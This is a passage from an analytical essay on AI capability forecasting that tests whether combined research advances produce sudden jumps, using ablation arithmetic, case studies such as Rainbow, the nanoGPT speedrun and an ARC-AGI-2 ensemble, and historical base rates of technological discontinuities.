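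Whether the first condition holds depends on the use. An agent that completes nine jobs in ten may be worthless for making unsupervised payments but quite valuable for drafting code that a programmer will check. Users can therefore start with tasks that tolerate errors and move to stricter ones as the system improves. Learning in the weights could also start small, with monthly updates or a single narrow job. Christiano's argument is strongest where such partial uses exist.

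The fourth condition matters for any forecast based on released models. If a company withholds a strong model for a year before releasing it, the public index can jump even though the company's internal progress was smooth.

### Which model each of Herd's premises requires

Herd's argument shifts between these models. Language models' lack of some human capacities matters most if those capacities are necessary components. If gains simply add up, supplying a missing capacity would only add one more gain.

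He also pointed out that many small groups can add capacities cheaply. This makes progress smoother in the averaging model and faster in Weitzman's model, where cheap experiments raise the number of combinations that people can test. The premise supports Herd's conclusion only if promising combinations remain undiscovered for lack of testing.

His step from people to software requires the advances to interact, which the averaging model rules out. They do interact if the skills multiply. The system with three skills at 0.9 and two at 0.1 succeeds 0.73% of the time. Raising either weak skill alone to 0.9 adds 5.8 percentage points, so the separate gains sum to about 12. Raising both adds 58, which makes the advances complementary by the usual definition. On a logarithmic scale, however, the extra gain disappears, because each improvement multiplies success by nine whether or not the other is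 present. A claim that two advances are worth more together therefore has to specify the scale.

Skills that multiply each other's effects aren't enough to make progress compound, because they can't take a system past 100% on a task, and progress slows as they approach their limits. For progress to keep speeding up, advances must lead to further advances, either through new combinations that researchers have the capacity to test or through AI that does research itself. Human thinking provides some evidence that abilities interact, but not that either process will continue.

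In all the models, the timing of advances is separate from how they combine. Two complementary advances that arrive three years apart produce two rises in capability, unless the first has no visible effect until the second removes a strict bottleneck.

### Observations that would tell the models apart

If gains from separate lines of research are independent and add together, progress should become more even from quarter to quarter as the number of lines grows. If it stays uneven, the lines probably share causes or a few gains are much larger than the rest. Checking this would require a capability index that keeps the same mix of tests throughout.

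Removing one component at a time gives a more direct answer. Suppose researchers take the memory out of a weak agent and then out of a strong one:

- If gains add up, both agents lose about the same number of points.
- If skills multiply, both lose about the same proportion of their success, so the strong agent loses more points.
- If memory is a strict bottleneck, both agents fall to the level that the lack of memory allows, and improving their other skills doesn't help until the memory is back.

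Weitzman's model predicts that the pace of progress will depend on how many experiments researchers can run. A company that doubles the computation it uses for testing should find useful combinations nearly twice as fast, and researchers should keep discovering techniques published years earlier that work well together. If good ideas are scarce, extra computation will help much less.

Christiano's argument implies that before a new kind of memory transforms what agents can do, a worse version should already be earning money in narrow jobs and have been improving there for at least several months.

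Byrnes's hypothesis is the hardest to test in advance, because he expects the new method to look unimpressive until less than two years before superintelligence, and perhaps until the week superintelligence arrives. Smooth progress in language models is therefore almost no evidence against his hypothesis. A small brain-like system that learned a wide range of new tasks without imitating human text would be evidence for it. If such a system then needed many years of work by large teams to match people, that would be strong evidence against it.

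## Experiments that combined several advances

In an ablation study, AI researchers remove one component at a time and test the system without it. A system with six optional components has 64 possible versions, but an ablation study needs only seven: the full system and six versions that each lack one component.

Ablation has a weakness, because the loss in performance from removing a part depends on which other parts remain. If a document goes through two equally good spell-checkers, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both would appear nearly useless. A torch needs both its bulb and its battery, so each would appear to contribute all of the light when removed, but none when added alone to an empty torch.

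### A test with four results

To find out whether methods A and B complement each other, an experimenter needs four scores: one with neither method, one with A only, one with B only, and one with both. The interaction is then

interaction = both − A only − B only + neither

If it is positive, the methods are worth more together than the sum of what each adds alone. If it is negative, they overlap. Because the answer can change with the scale, it helps to calculate a ratio as well:

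ratio = (both × neither) / (A only × B only)

A ratio above 1 means that the combined gain exceeds even the product of the separate gains. In these invented results, the first three scores stay the same and only the last one changes:

| Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 40 | 42 | −8 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | +10 | 1.00 |
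| 20 | 30 | 40 | 75 | +25 | 1.25 |

In the third row, the combined gain in points is larger than the sum of the separate gains, but the combined ratio is no larger than the product of the separate ratios. Only the last row supports complementarity on both scales.

Small tests rarely show whether two advances interact. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points. The interaction estimate combines four scores, so its standard error is about ten points if their errors are independent. Using the same questions in all four runs reduces the error.

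### Rainbow

In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) combined six improvements to DQN, an agent that learned to play Atari video games from screen images. DQN predicts how much reward will follow each possible action, and learns by training repeatedly on a store of its past moves. The team scored agents on 57 games, with 0% for random play and 100% for the average score of a human expert, and reported the median score across games. DQN's median was 79%.

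| Method | What it changes | Median score when added to DQN | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | Corrects a tendency to overestimate rewards | 117% | Little |
| Prioritized replay | Trains more often on moves the agent predicted badly | 140% (with double Q-learning) | Large loss |
| Dueling networks | Separates the value of a situation from the value of each action | 151% (with double Q-learning) | Little |
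| Multi-step learning | Counts several real rewards before relying on a prediction | No figure | Large loss |
| Distributional learning | Predicts a range of possible rewards, not only the average | 164% | Moderate loss |
| Noisy networks | Adds learned randomness, so that the agent explores | 118% | Some loss, but gains in a few games |

The combined agent, Rainbow, scored 223%. It matched DQN's final performance after 7 million frames of play, in a full run of 200 million.

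Hessel and colleagues call the methods largely complementary because the combination outperforms each method alone. By the stricter definition, the methods overlap. Double Q-learning adds 38 points to DQN, and prioritized replay and dueling networks add 23 and 34 to DQN with double Q-learning. Distributional learning adds 85 to DQN, and noisy networks add 39. These five gains sum to 219 points, but Rainbow gained only 144 over DQN, even with multi-step learning as a sixth method. The comparison is rough, since medians do not add exactly and some of the scores come from separate papers.

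The methods also rank differently depending on whether they are added to DQN or removed from Rainbow. Distributional learning gave DQN its largest gain, but removing prioritized replay hurt Rainbow more, even though adding it to DQN had gained only 23 points. Double Q-learning helped DQN, but removing it from Rainbow made little difference. The team attributes this to Rainbow's distributional component, which could not represent large rewards and so tended to underestimate them, leaving few overestimates for double Q-learning to correct. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites later work that found different interactions on smaller benchmarks.

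Overlapping methods can still produce a jump when combined. The best score had risen from DQN's 79% in 2015 to 164% in 2017, or about 42 points a year. Rainbow added another 59 points later in 2017, more than a year's progress at that rate. This trend is weak evidence because it rests on two dates and a single benchmark. But the parts had been available for some time, and multi-step learning dates from 1988. The gains had built up because nobody had yet tried all six parts together, much like the untested combinations in Weitzman's model.

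### Converting gains into training compute

Atari scores cannot be compared with gains in mathematics or programming. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore translated improvements made after pretraining into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They calculated it in four steps:

1. Take the performance of a model trained with an amount of computation *C*.
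2. Take its performance with the improvement added.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training computation that an unimproved model would need to perform as well.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

For example, OpenAI trained a verifier to rate 100 candidate answers to each school mathematics problem. A model with 6 billion weights and the verifier beat a model with 175 billion weights and no verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the verifier's compute-equivalent gain was more than 26. Most of the improvements in the review had gains above 5. Adding them typically took less than 1% of the original training computation, although some increased the computation needed for each answer, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

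These numbers can be multiplied if the second gain was measured with the first improvement already in place. Gains of 5 and 20 would then together be worth 100 times the training compute. If each gain comes from a separate paper that used a plain model as its baseline, multiplying them may be badly wrong, because the gains may overlap.

Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain from training Minerva, a Google model for science and mathematics, on cleaned scientific papers, first alone and then with majority voting. Adding voting raised the estimate from 1,700 to 1.2 million on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only from 5 to 6 on GSM8k, which has easier problems. They consider some of these estimates implausibly high. Where extra pretraining barely raises a score, a modest improvement can look equivalent to an enormous amount of computation. The comparison also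 has no result for voting without the cleaned papers, so the interaction between the two methods is unknown.

DeepMind added six improvements, one after another, to AlphaCode, its system for programming contests. The share of problems it solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2%. Three of the additions lowered the score slightly, possibly by chance. In their review, Davidson and colleagues estimated that all six together helped about as much as using six times the training compute, which is roughly the gain they found from one good method. They left open how much a large set of improvements could add when combined.

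### The nanoGPT speedrun

A public contest provides a much longer sequence of additions. In the nanoGPT speedrun, anyone can submit a faster way to train a small language model to a fixed target on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target is a loss of 3.28, where loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Ecosyste.ms, a site that mirrors the contest's record list, dates the 45-minute baseline to 28 May 2024. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the first ten records:

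| Record | Minutes | Time saved | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | | Baseline |
| 2 | 31.4 | 30% | Better learning rate and encoding of word positions |
| 3 | 24.9 | 21% | Muon, a new algorithm for adjusting the weights |
| 4 | 22.3 | 10% | Improvements to Muon |
| 5 | 15.2 | 32% | Four changes to the network's design |
| 6 | 13.1 | 14% | Muon's work divided among the chips |
| 7 | 12.0 | 8% | Newer version of the PyTorch software |
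| 8 | 10.8 | 10% | Separate weights for reading and producing words |
| 9 | 8.2 | 24% | Shortcut connections and two other changes |
| 10 | 7.8 | 5% | A less precise number format |

The largest proportional reduction in the record time, from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes, came from four changes combined. By February 2026 the record was 96.8 seconds, and *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI system's entry cut it to 95.2 seconds. In June, a post by Wang (2026) reported a further cut from 79.7 to 77.3 seconds.

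Training time thus fell 35-fold in about two years, halving about every five months. The first nine steps were uneven, but at that average pace the largest was worth less than three months of progress, well short of a one-year jump. Later steps were smaller. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes that drop to 16 changes and roughly estimates that each saved between half a second and four seconds. The estimates total 28 seconds, so the largest change supplied only a seventh of the savings.

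This is close to the averaging model, but people submit a change to the contest only if it helps on top of the current record, so methods that clash with earlier ones never appear in the list. The contest also measures training time, so code that uses the chips better counts as an improvement even though it doesn't help the model learn more from the same computation.

The speedrun contest has produced new methods as well as combinations of old ones. Developers later used one of the new methods, Muon, to train the large Chinese model Kimi K2. In an experiment by the company Prime Intellect, AI agents working on the speedrun were good at combining known methods but needed new ideas from record-setting runs by humans.

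### Which innovations made training more efficient

Gains from small changes to a small model may be weak evidence about frontier models. Ho and colleagues had estimated that training efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, meaning that developers could reach the same performance with 1/22,000 of the computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the innovations responsible.

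They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million weights. Training took 1.67 times as much computation with an older algorithm for adjusting the weights, and 1.87 times as much with an older placement of normalization, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Most other changes mattered less. Together, all the innovations they tested, including the transformer itself, made this small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main earlier design for language models, which reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

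They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. For each design, the part of the loss that training can remove followed a power law:

removable loss = *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

where *C* is the training computation and *α* sets how quickly more computation helps. They measured an *α* of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The difference looks small, but it means that the transformer's advantage roughly doubles each time the LSTM's computation increases tenfold.

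Extending these curves to the training budgets of 2023 gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

- The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352.
- A better division of computation between model size and training text contributed 3.7. Developers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the DeepMind model that established it.
- Everything else contributed about 2.6.

On a logarithmic scale, the first two account for 88% of the gain, and the transformer alone for 72%.

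The total is very uncertain. The models in these scaling experiments had at most 29 million weights, and the team extrapolated the curves far beyond that size. With the curve fixed to the measured loss at one point, changing the gap between the two *α* values by a quarter moves the total from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two large changes still account for most of the gain in each case. The experiments don't cover better training data or the later reasoning models.

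If the result is roughly right, counting advances is a poor way to predict progress, because one innovation can outweigh dozens of others. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms is less smooth than the usual trend lines suggest. At 2017 budgets, the transformer's gain was about 77-fold, equal to nearly six years of progress at the average rate they found for 2012 to 2023. This figure probably overstates the improvement at the time, because they compared the transformer with a plain LSTM that lacked later refinements. Much of the benefit came afterwards, as companies bought more computation, so a single large advance can contribute to a fairly smooth trend for years.

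The dependence on scale also makes important advances hard to recognise. A design that does only slightly better than existing ones in a small experiment, or even does worse, might be far better at the scale of frontier models. The research literature could already contain several such advances that no one has paid to test at large scale.

In a second result that bears on complementarity, Gundlach and colleagues replaced four components of a modern transformer with their older versions. Multiplying the losses from the separate replacements predicted a 3.55-fold difference in efficiency, but replacing all four together made only a 1.33-fold difference. With the change from LSTMs included, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They infer that multiplying individual gains exaggerates the total.

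That is correct for gains estimated by removal, but it doesn't mean the components overlap. Suppose two innovations each raise efficiency to 1.1 times the original when used alone, and to 2 times when used together. Removing either one from the full system cuts efficiency by a factor of 1.8. Multiplying the two losses gives an estimated gain of 3.3, well above the true gain of 2. The estimate is too high because the innovations depend on each other. The team compares this to a modern car with a Model T engine, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts do not fit.

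Rainbow's separate gains also added up to more than its combined gain, but they were measured by adding methods to a simple agent, so the excess does indicate overlap. The evidence that the transformer's components depend on each other is only suggestive, because the team didn't test each modern component alone in the old model. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because a different way of comparing the training runs gave a joint gain of 2.7 instead of 1.33, much closer to the prediction.

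### Land's ARC-AGI-2 system

The most recent case combines finished models from competing companies. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that Land, an independent researcher, built for the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. On 3 February 2026, ARC Prize announced that the system had a verified score of 72.9%. The next best entries, GPT-5.2 Pro and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro by the company Poetiq, scored 54.2% and 54.0%.

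The system works as follows:

1. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 produce up to 29 candidate answers to each puzzle. Eight come from reasoning about the grids as text, ten from looking at them as images, and eleven from writing a program that transforms the grid.
2. If the first few candidates agree, the system skips the rest to save money.
3. Three copies of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads all the candidates with their reasoning and picks a first and second choice.
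4. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one. The two answers with the most points become the system's two permitted guesses.

Land could measure some contributions on the public puzzles, which have 167 test grids. The system solved 128 of them. In 16 of the 39 it missed, at least one candidate was correct but wasn't chosen. The judges solved seven more grids than a majority vote would have. On one of these, twelve candidates had the same wrong answer and eight had another, and the judges picked the only correct candidate.

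His data also allow a four-way comparison. On 130 grids the system generated all 29 candidates, and the number with at least one correct candidate depends on which kinds are included:

| Kinds of candidate | Grids with a correct candidate |
|---|---|
| Programs only | 95 |
| Programs and text | 102 |
| Programs and images | 106 |
| All three | 108 |

Programs alone solve 95 grids. Adding text raises the total to 102, adding images raises it to 106, and adding both raises it to 108. The combined gain of 13 is five less than the sum of the separate gains (an interaction of −5), because text and images both solve five of the grids that programs miss. Some of the added coverage may also come from having more tries.

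However, this count could not have shown complementarity. A grid counts as covered if any one candidate is right, so two kinds of candidate together can cover at most the sum of what each covers alone. They could be worth more than that sum only if the judges combined several wrong candidates into a correct answer. Land allowed this, and it solved one grid. Between them, the candidates had the rooms in the puzzle, the arrows between the rooms and the recolouring right, but no single candidate had all three right.

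The combination cost $38.99 per puzzle, while GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle. Each of Land's main scores comes from a single run, and he did not run full ablations because each run costs about $2,400. Several plausible additions made the system worse. Giving the models hints from an earlier attempt, or detailed instructions on how to reason, made their answers more alike and lost correct answers that only a minority had given.

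The advantage over single models was also temporary. Land reports that models released after he submitted the system in December 2025 had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost, and that a new model sometimes nearly doubles its predecessor's score on this benchmark. His combination scored about a third higher than the best single model, which is a large gain for one person to make without training a model, but smaller than the gain a new generation of models can bring.

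### Memory and stronger reasoning

None of these cases tests memory together with better reasoning, the combination that matters most to Herd's argument. The ARC-AGI-3 results described earlier come closest, because OpenAI's harness features act as a form of memory. Those features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and the stronger GPT-6 Astra's from 62.7% to 99.9%.

Memory raised Astra's score from 62.7 to 99.9 and Sol's from 13.3 to 38.3. Astra, the stronger model, therefore gained about 12 points more, which is the interaction effect. Sol gained more in relative terms, since its score nearly tripled while Astra's rose by 59%. Neither comparison is reliable, because Sol played the public games and Astra a different set, Astra had almost no room left to improve, and the two models differ in much more than reasoning. A better experiment would use one set of games that neither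 model can finish, and would vary a model's reasoning training and its memory separately.

Across these experiments, combining methods usually beats the best single method, but the combined gain is often smaller than the sum of the gains reported separately. These results may overstate the benefit of combining methods, since researchers are more likely to publish combinations that work. Methods may strongly complement each other, but the evidence for this comes from one puzzle grid, an uncertain comparison of transformers and two models tested on different games.

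The timing of combinations may matter as much as their strength. Rainbow gained more than a year of progress at once because some of its methods had existed for years before anyone combined them. In the speedrun, people build on each record as soon as it appears, so few uncombined gains accumulate and progress comes in small steps. AI companies work in both ways. They can try a new memory tool or judge within days, but a change to pretraining may have to wait for the next large training run. Advances that need such a run are therefore the most likely to arrive together.

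## Taking a base rate from the history of technology

To find out how often technology jumps, a forecaster needs a count of jumps and a count of the trends in which they could have happened. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) provides both. AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from building height to message speed, and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once.

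### How the researchers chose their trends

AI Impacts asked on Facebook and Quora for examples of abrupt progress, offered a bounty for them, and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. This produced about ninety suggestions, around fifty of which it never investigated or never finished investigating. It favoured cases that looked likely to contain a jump and had data that was easy to find. AI Impacts acknowledges that it followed no formal procedure and that the collection is probably heavily skewed towards large jumps.

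They recorded departures of ten years or more and judged which were robust, meaning clearly outside the old trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten robust jumps of over a century:

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
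| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
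| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

Five more events were robust jumps of ten to a hundred years: the warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa (2009). Another 48 events departed from the researchers' best guess by at least ten years, but the trends were too noisy or sparse for this to be surprising.

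A technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it had caused a sudden jump in progress. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly. Eli Whitney's cotton gin may have produced a jump equal to 10 to 25 years of progress, but the data are doubtful.

### Why the totals differ

The study's totals differ mainly because one event can cause jumps in several trends. The 1919 flight, for example, set records for both passengers and weapons.

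| | All jumps of ten years or more | Robust | Robust and over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 63 | 15 | 10 |
| Jumps, counted separately in each trend | 88 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 (53%) | 16 (42%) | 12 (32%) |

Grace's post gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in others. The percentages fit 38, since 20 out of 37 would be 54%. The summary page and Grace also use "robust" in different senses. The page describes five bridge records as robust to slight changes in the assumed trend, whereas Grace considers only the George Washington Bridge clearly out of line with the trend.

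People suggested these trends because they looked abrupt, so the percentages don't measure how common jumps are among all trends. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 technological trends contain a jump, and that people suggest half of those but only 5% of the other 900. The list would then have 50 trends with jumps and 45 without, so 53% of the listed trends would have jumps, compared with 10% of all trends. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The figures could also be too low, since the researchers studied some trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

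### Where the jumps occurred

The frequency of jumps varied greatly with the type of metric. Sixteen of the study's trends tracked product features, such as the size of ships, that are useful but are not the product's whole purpose. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Six trends measured something closer to a product's overall performance. They had two jumps in total, neither larger than a century of progress at the previous rate.

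A narrow metric can jump while a broader one hardly moves. The telegraph of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was far quicker than a ship for a short message, but a ship was faster for anything over about 1,400 words. The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which fits the earlier warships better.

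Grace also found that jumps often came with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had at least one sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old rate.

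The researchers offer hypotheses about what caused the jumps. Some followed a fundamental change in method, such as the switch from ships to aircraft. Others happened on measures that few people were trying to improve. The *Great Eastern* seems to have existed mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel wanted to build it. Its owners never filled its holds, and it ran at a loss for years.

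### Powered flight

The 1919 transatlantic flight shows how to calculate a jump and how gradual progress can cause one. Steamships took more than ten days to cross the Atlantic in the late 1830s and about six by the 1870s, according to *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. By 1909 the steamship record was about 26 knots. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at 106 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) equates this jump to 351 years of progress at past rates.

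Measuring the trend from recent ships alone gives a smaller jump. The steamship *Oregon* set a record of 18.6 knots in 1884, and the record rose by 7.4 knots over the next 25 years, or about 0.3 knots a year. At that rate, the 80 knots gained in 1919 represent 270 years of progress. Subtracting the ten years since the previous record leaves a jump of 260 years. If we instead treat the earlier rise as exponential growth, the rate is about 1.35% a year. At that rate, the record would have taken about 105 years to reach 106 knots, so the jump is only 95 years. Every version gives a large jump, but the last one falls below AI Impacts' 100-year threshold.

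Aircraft had improved steadily. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, the speed of the fastest liner in 1909, so it would have been about six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the ocean. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. Sixteen years of gains in aircraft speed therefore appeared in the transatlantic speed record all at once, when aircraft could fly far enough to cross. The airspeed record had only one jump of over ten years between 1903 and 1976, in 1956.

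Several lines of work contributed to powered flight, including wing design, methods of control and light petrol engines. They were partly independent, since much of the work on engines was for cars. Each was necessary, as in the bottleneck model, but combining them produced no jump in airspeed because the first aircraft were so poor. The jump came later, in one use with a strict requirement. Someone who had tracked range and speed separately could have predicted it. Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles, which can only reach another continent if they travel extremely fast.

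### Nuclear weapons

In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT by weight. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) puts the best explosives at 4,500 times the power of TNT by weight by 1945 and 5 million times by 1960, so another thousandfold gain followed the jump within 15 years. The bomb required advances in nuclear physics, in producing uranium and plutonium, and in precisely shaped conventional explosives. These advances were hardly independent, because they were all pursued to exploit the discovery of nuclear fission and the same government programme paid for them.

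They also don't explain the size of the jump. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes it to nuclear reactions releasing vastly more energy than chemical ones. The bomb is therefore better evidence for Byrnes's view that one new method opens up far more capability than for the view that many ordinary advances compound.

Cost shows no such jump. In 2014 dollars, an additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 with the development costs shared among the nine bombs built by then. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT excludes the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a general reason for the difference: progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because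 they look hard for small improvements and find them. Christiano's argument for gradual change also relies on people making this kind of effort.

Spending may also cause jumps. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* recounts that physicists mostly came to think a bomb was plausible from about 1939, and that within a few years the United States spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP on it. The United States may have spent the money because it expected a jump, or the spending may have caused the jump by fitting decades of work into a few years. AI companies already spend heavily, so spending on language models is unlikely to surge from almost nothing in the same way, but spending on a neglected alternative could.

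### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion. That is 25 doublings in 51 years. Engineers achieved this through many separate innovations, including finer methods of printing circuits, copper wiring, new insulating materials and transistors that stand up from the surface of the chip.

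The steady growth in transistor counts is the best-known case of many advances producing a smooth trend, but it does not show that independent advances average out. For decades the chip industry used shared road maps that set out what each kind of equipment would have to do and by when. Companies directed money to whatever threatened to delay the next generation of chips, so planning probably made the trend smoother than it would have been by chance. The choice of metric also hides some unevenness. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, while transistor counts kept climbing.

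Communications technology had less central planning, and it also progressed smoothly. AI Impacts tracked how much information a link could carry and how far from 1840 to 2015. It found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, even though the technology changed from telegraph wires to optical fibre.

Computer chess has a similar record. Elo points measure players' strength, and a larger gap means the stronger player is expected to win more often. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, reports in *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* that chess programs gained around 50 points a year for four decades, with about half the gain coming from better hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* identifies one notable departure from the trend between 1984 and 2018, a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the previous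 rate. Some readers of Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) objected that a steady gain in Elo is really an exponential gain in quality. Even if they are right, changing the scale does not change how many years of progress a jump represents.

### AlexNet

AlexNet, the image-recognition program that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, fits the idea of combined advances better than any of these. It combined a large set of labelled photographs, graphics processors built for video games, and convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns in every part of an image. Different people had developed each of these for different reasons. The photographs had been available since 2009, and LeNet, a well-known convolutional network, dates from 1998.

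The best error rate in the ImageNet contest was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, AlexNet cut it to 16.4%, or 15.3% in a version trained on extra images. The drop from 25.8% to 16.4% equals 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year. Only one year had passed, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at four years if the logarithm of the error rate was falling steadily, and six if its reciprocal was rising steadily.

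AI Impacts did not count this as a jump because it amounted to less than ten years of progress at the old rate. It does count under the one-year threshold suggested here for AI. However, the old rate is based on a single year's improvement, so if that year was unusually slow, the calculation exaggerates the jump.

### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beat the European Go champion in 2015 and the world-class player Lee Sedol in March 2016. It combined neural networks with tree search through possible moves, and it improved by playing against itself. Earlier programs had used each of these techniques.

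computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* explains that faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, because the search methods of the time couldn't make good use of them. A new kind of tree search changed that in 2006, and programmers began to add neural networks in late 2014. The advance in search made existing hardware gains more useful, which is the kind of complementarity Herd's argument depends on. Even so, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) finds that programs took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman play.

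The size of AlphaGo's jump depends on whether one holds hardware fixed. Just before the match with Lee, Brundage compared versions of the program on different hardware in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. The smallest, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, was rated around 2,200, only slightly above the leading earlier programs, Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest, with 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, was rated well over 3,000. AlphaGo therefore gained at least 800 points from hardware alone. By the standard formula, which srconstantin (2017) also uses in *performance trends in ai*, a lead of *d* points corresponds to odds of winning of 10^(*d*/400) to 1, so an 800-point lead means odds of 100 to 1.

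Hardware can't account for all of AlphaGo's performance. Facebook's program used up to 64 graphics processors but played only at the level of a strong amateur, though it had fewer ordinary processors and a much smaller team than AlphaGo. Brundage could not find a clean comparison on equal hardware and concluded that AlphaGo's methods probably improved performance, but by far less than the headline results suggest.

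The forecasts are equally mixed. Some experts had expected a program as strong as AlphaGo to be a decade away. But in 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only one year off. Progress slowed after that, so a later extrapolation would probably have given a later date. Brundage thought AlphaGo might have been a few years early. A large part of that lead came from a rich company putting 15 to 20 people and a lot of computing power into a problem that had mostly attracted small teams.

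### Human evolution

Yudkowsky argues that a fairly small biological change set humans apart from chimpanzees. This example is more relevant than bridges or guns because it concerns general intelligence itself. Many traits contributed to the difference, including larger brains, language, skilled hands and long childhoods. They were not independent, because they evolved in the same bodies and each changed how useful the others were.

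Whether human evolution produced a jump in capability depends on the measure. Brain volume roughly tripled over about three million years. Modern humans appeared about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and nuclear physics is little more than a century old. The brain did not change much after modern humans appeared, but people accumulated knowledge and passed it on. Much of what separates humans from chimpanzees therefore came from culture, long after the biological changes.

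A defender of the analogy can reply that chimpanzees had just as much time and accumulated very little knowledge. Perhaps a small change took humans past a threshold at which knowledge builds up across generations. Lasting memory might do something similar for AI. But language models already start with much of humanity's knowledge, because they learn from human writing.

Christiano replies that AI companies select for useful abilities, whereas evolution did not. This argument is stronger for abilities that companies measure than for those that appear as by-products of training. A score on a well-known index is among the things companies watch most closely.

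Human evolution cannot supply a base rate, because it happened once and only a species that had developed technology could ask how likely that was. It does show that a large change is possible, which is a reason not to set the probability of a sudden jump in AI capability at zero.

### The base rates a forecaster could defend

Although 32% of trends had a robust jump of over a century's progress, that figure is a poor guide to any particular two years, because some trends cover thousands of years. AI Impacts also gives a yearly rate for these jumps, averaging 0.1% per trend. (Pooling the years from all the trends gives only about 0.02%, because a few very long and poorly documented trends then dominate.) At 0.1% a year, the chance over two years is 0.2%.

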